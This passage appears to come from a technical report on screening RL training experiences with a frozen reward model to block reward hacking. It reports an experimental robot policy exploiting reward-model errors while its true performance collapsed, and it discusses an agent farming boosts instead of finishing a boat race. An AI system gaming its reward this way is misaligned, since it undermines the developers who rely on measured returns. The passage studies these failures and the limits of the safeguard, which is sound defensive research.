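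A simpler safeguard, training the agent on the frozen reward model instead of the observed reward and without screening, often did as well. The agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In another task, nine of the ten runs ended below the worst run with the true reward. In one run with a four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues saw the same kind of hidden loss with frozen reward models in Atari games.

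The method needs clean data at the start, and without it did no better than the standard algorithm. In the box task, 300 training steps on clean data were enough for every run to succeed. For the robots, random movements supplied suitable data because they rarely triggered the faults. Screening won't stop a wrong behaviour that the clean data already reward. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which the agent collects boosts forever instead of finishing the course. A reward model that had learned to reward boosts would give this behaviour a high score.

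Unfamiliar inputs can also make the reward model's predictions inaccurate. This happened when a grid world displayed ten supervisors instead of one, so the method rejected exploits less consistently, although nothing else about the task had changed.

The guarantee depends on this accuracy. Suppose the estimated return of each copy is within ε of its true return. An accepted experience can then leave the true return at most 2ε lower than training without it would have. The worst case occurs when the method overestimates the worse copy by ε and underestimates the better one by ε. If the test runs last n steps and follow the environment's real dynamics, then

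ε ≤ ε_R · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ · ε_Q,

where ε_R is the reward model's largest error on a single step and ε_Q is the critic's largest error. The grid worlds used γ = 0.95 and n = 30. An ε_R of 0.05 and an ε_Q of 1 would then give a limit of 1 for ε, so one accepted experience could lower the true return by up to 2 points. The guarantee covers one experience at a time, so such losses could add up over a long run.

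In the earlier example, a policy's true return falls from 10 to 6 while its predicted return rises from 10 to 12. The method would accept this change because it compares predicted returns. The guarantee allows this, because ε is at least 6 here, so the permitted loss is at least 12. Assuming that ε is small means assuming that large hidden losses can't occur. To find out whether ε is small, a developer has to measure the true return of the policies that the method compares.
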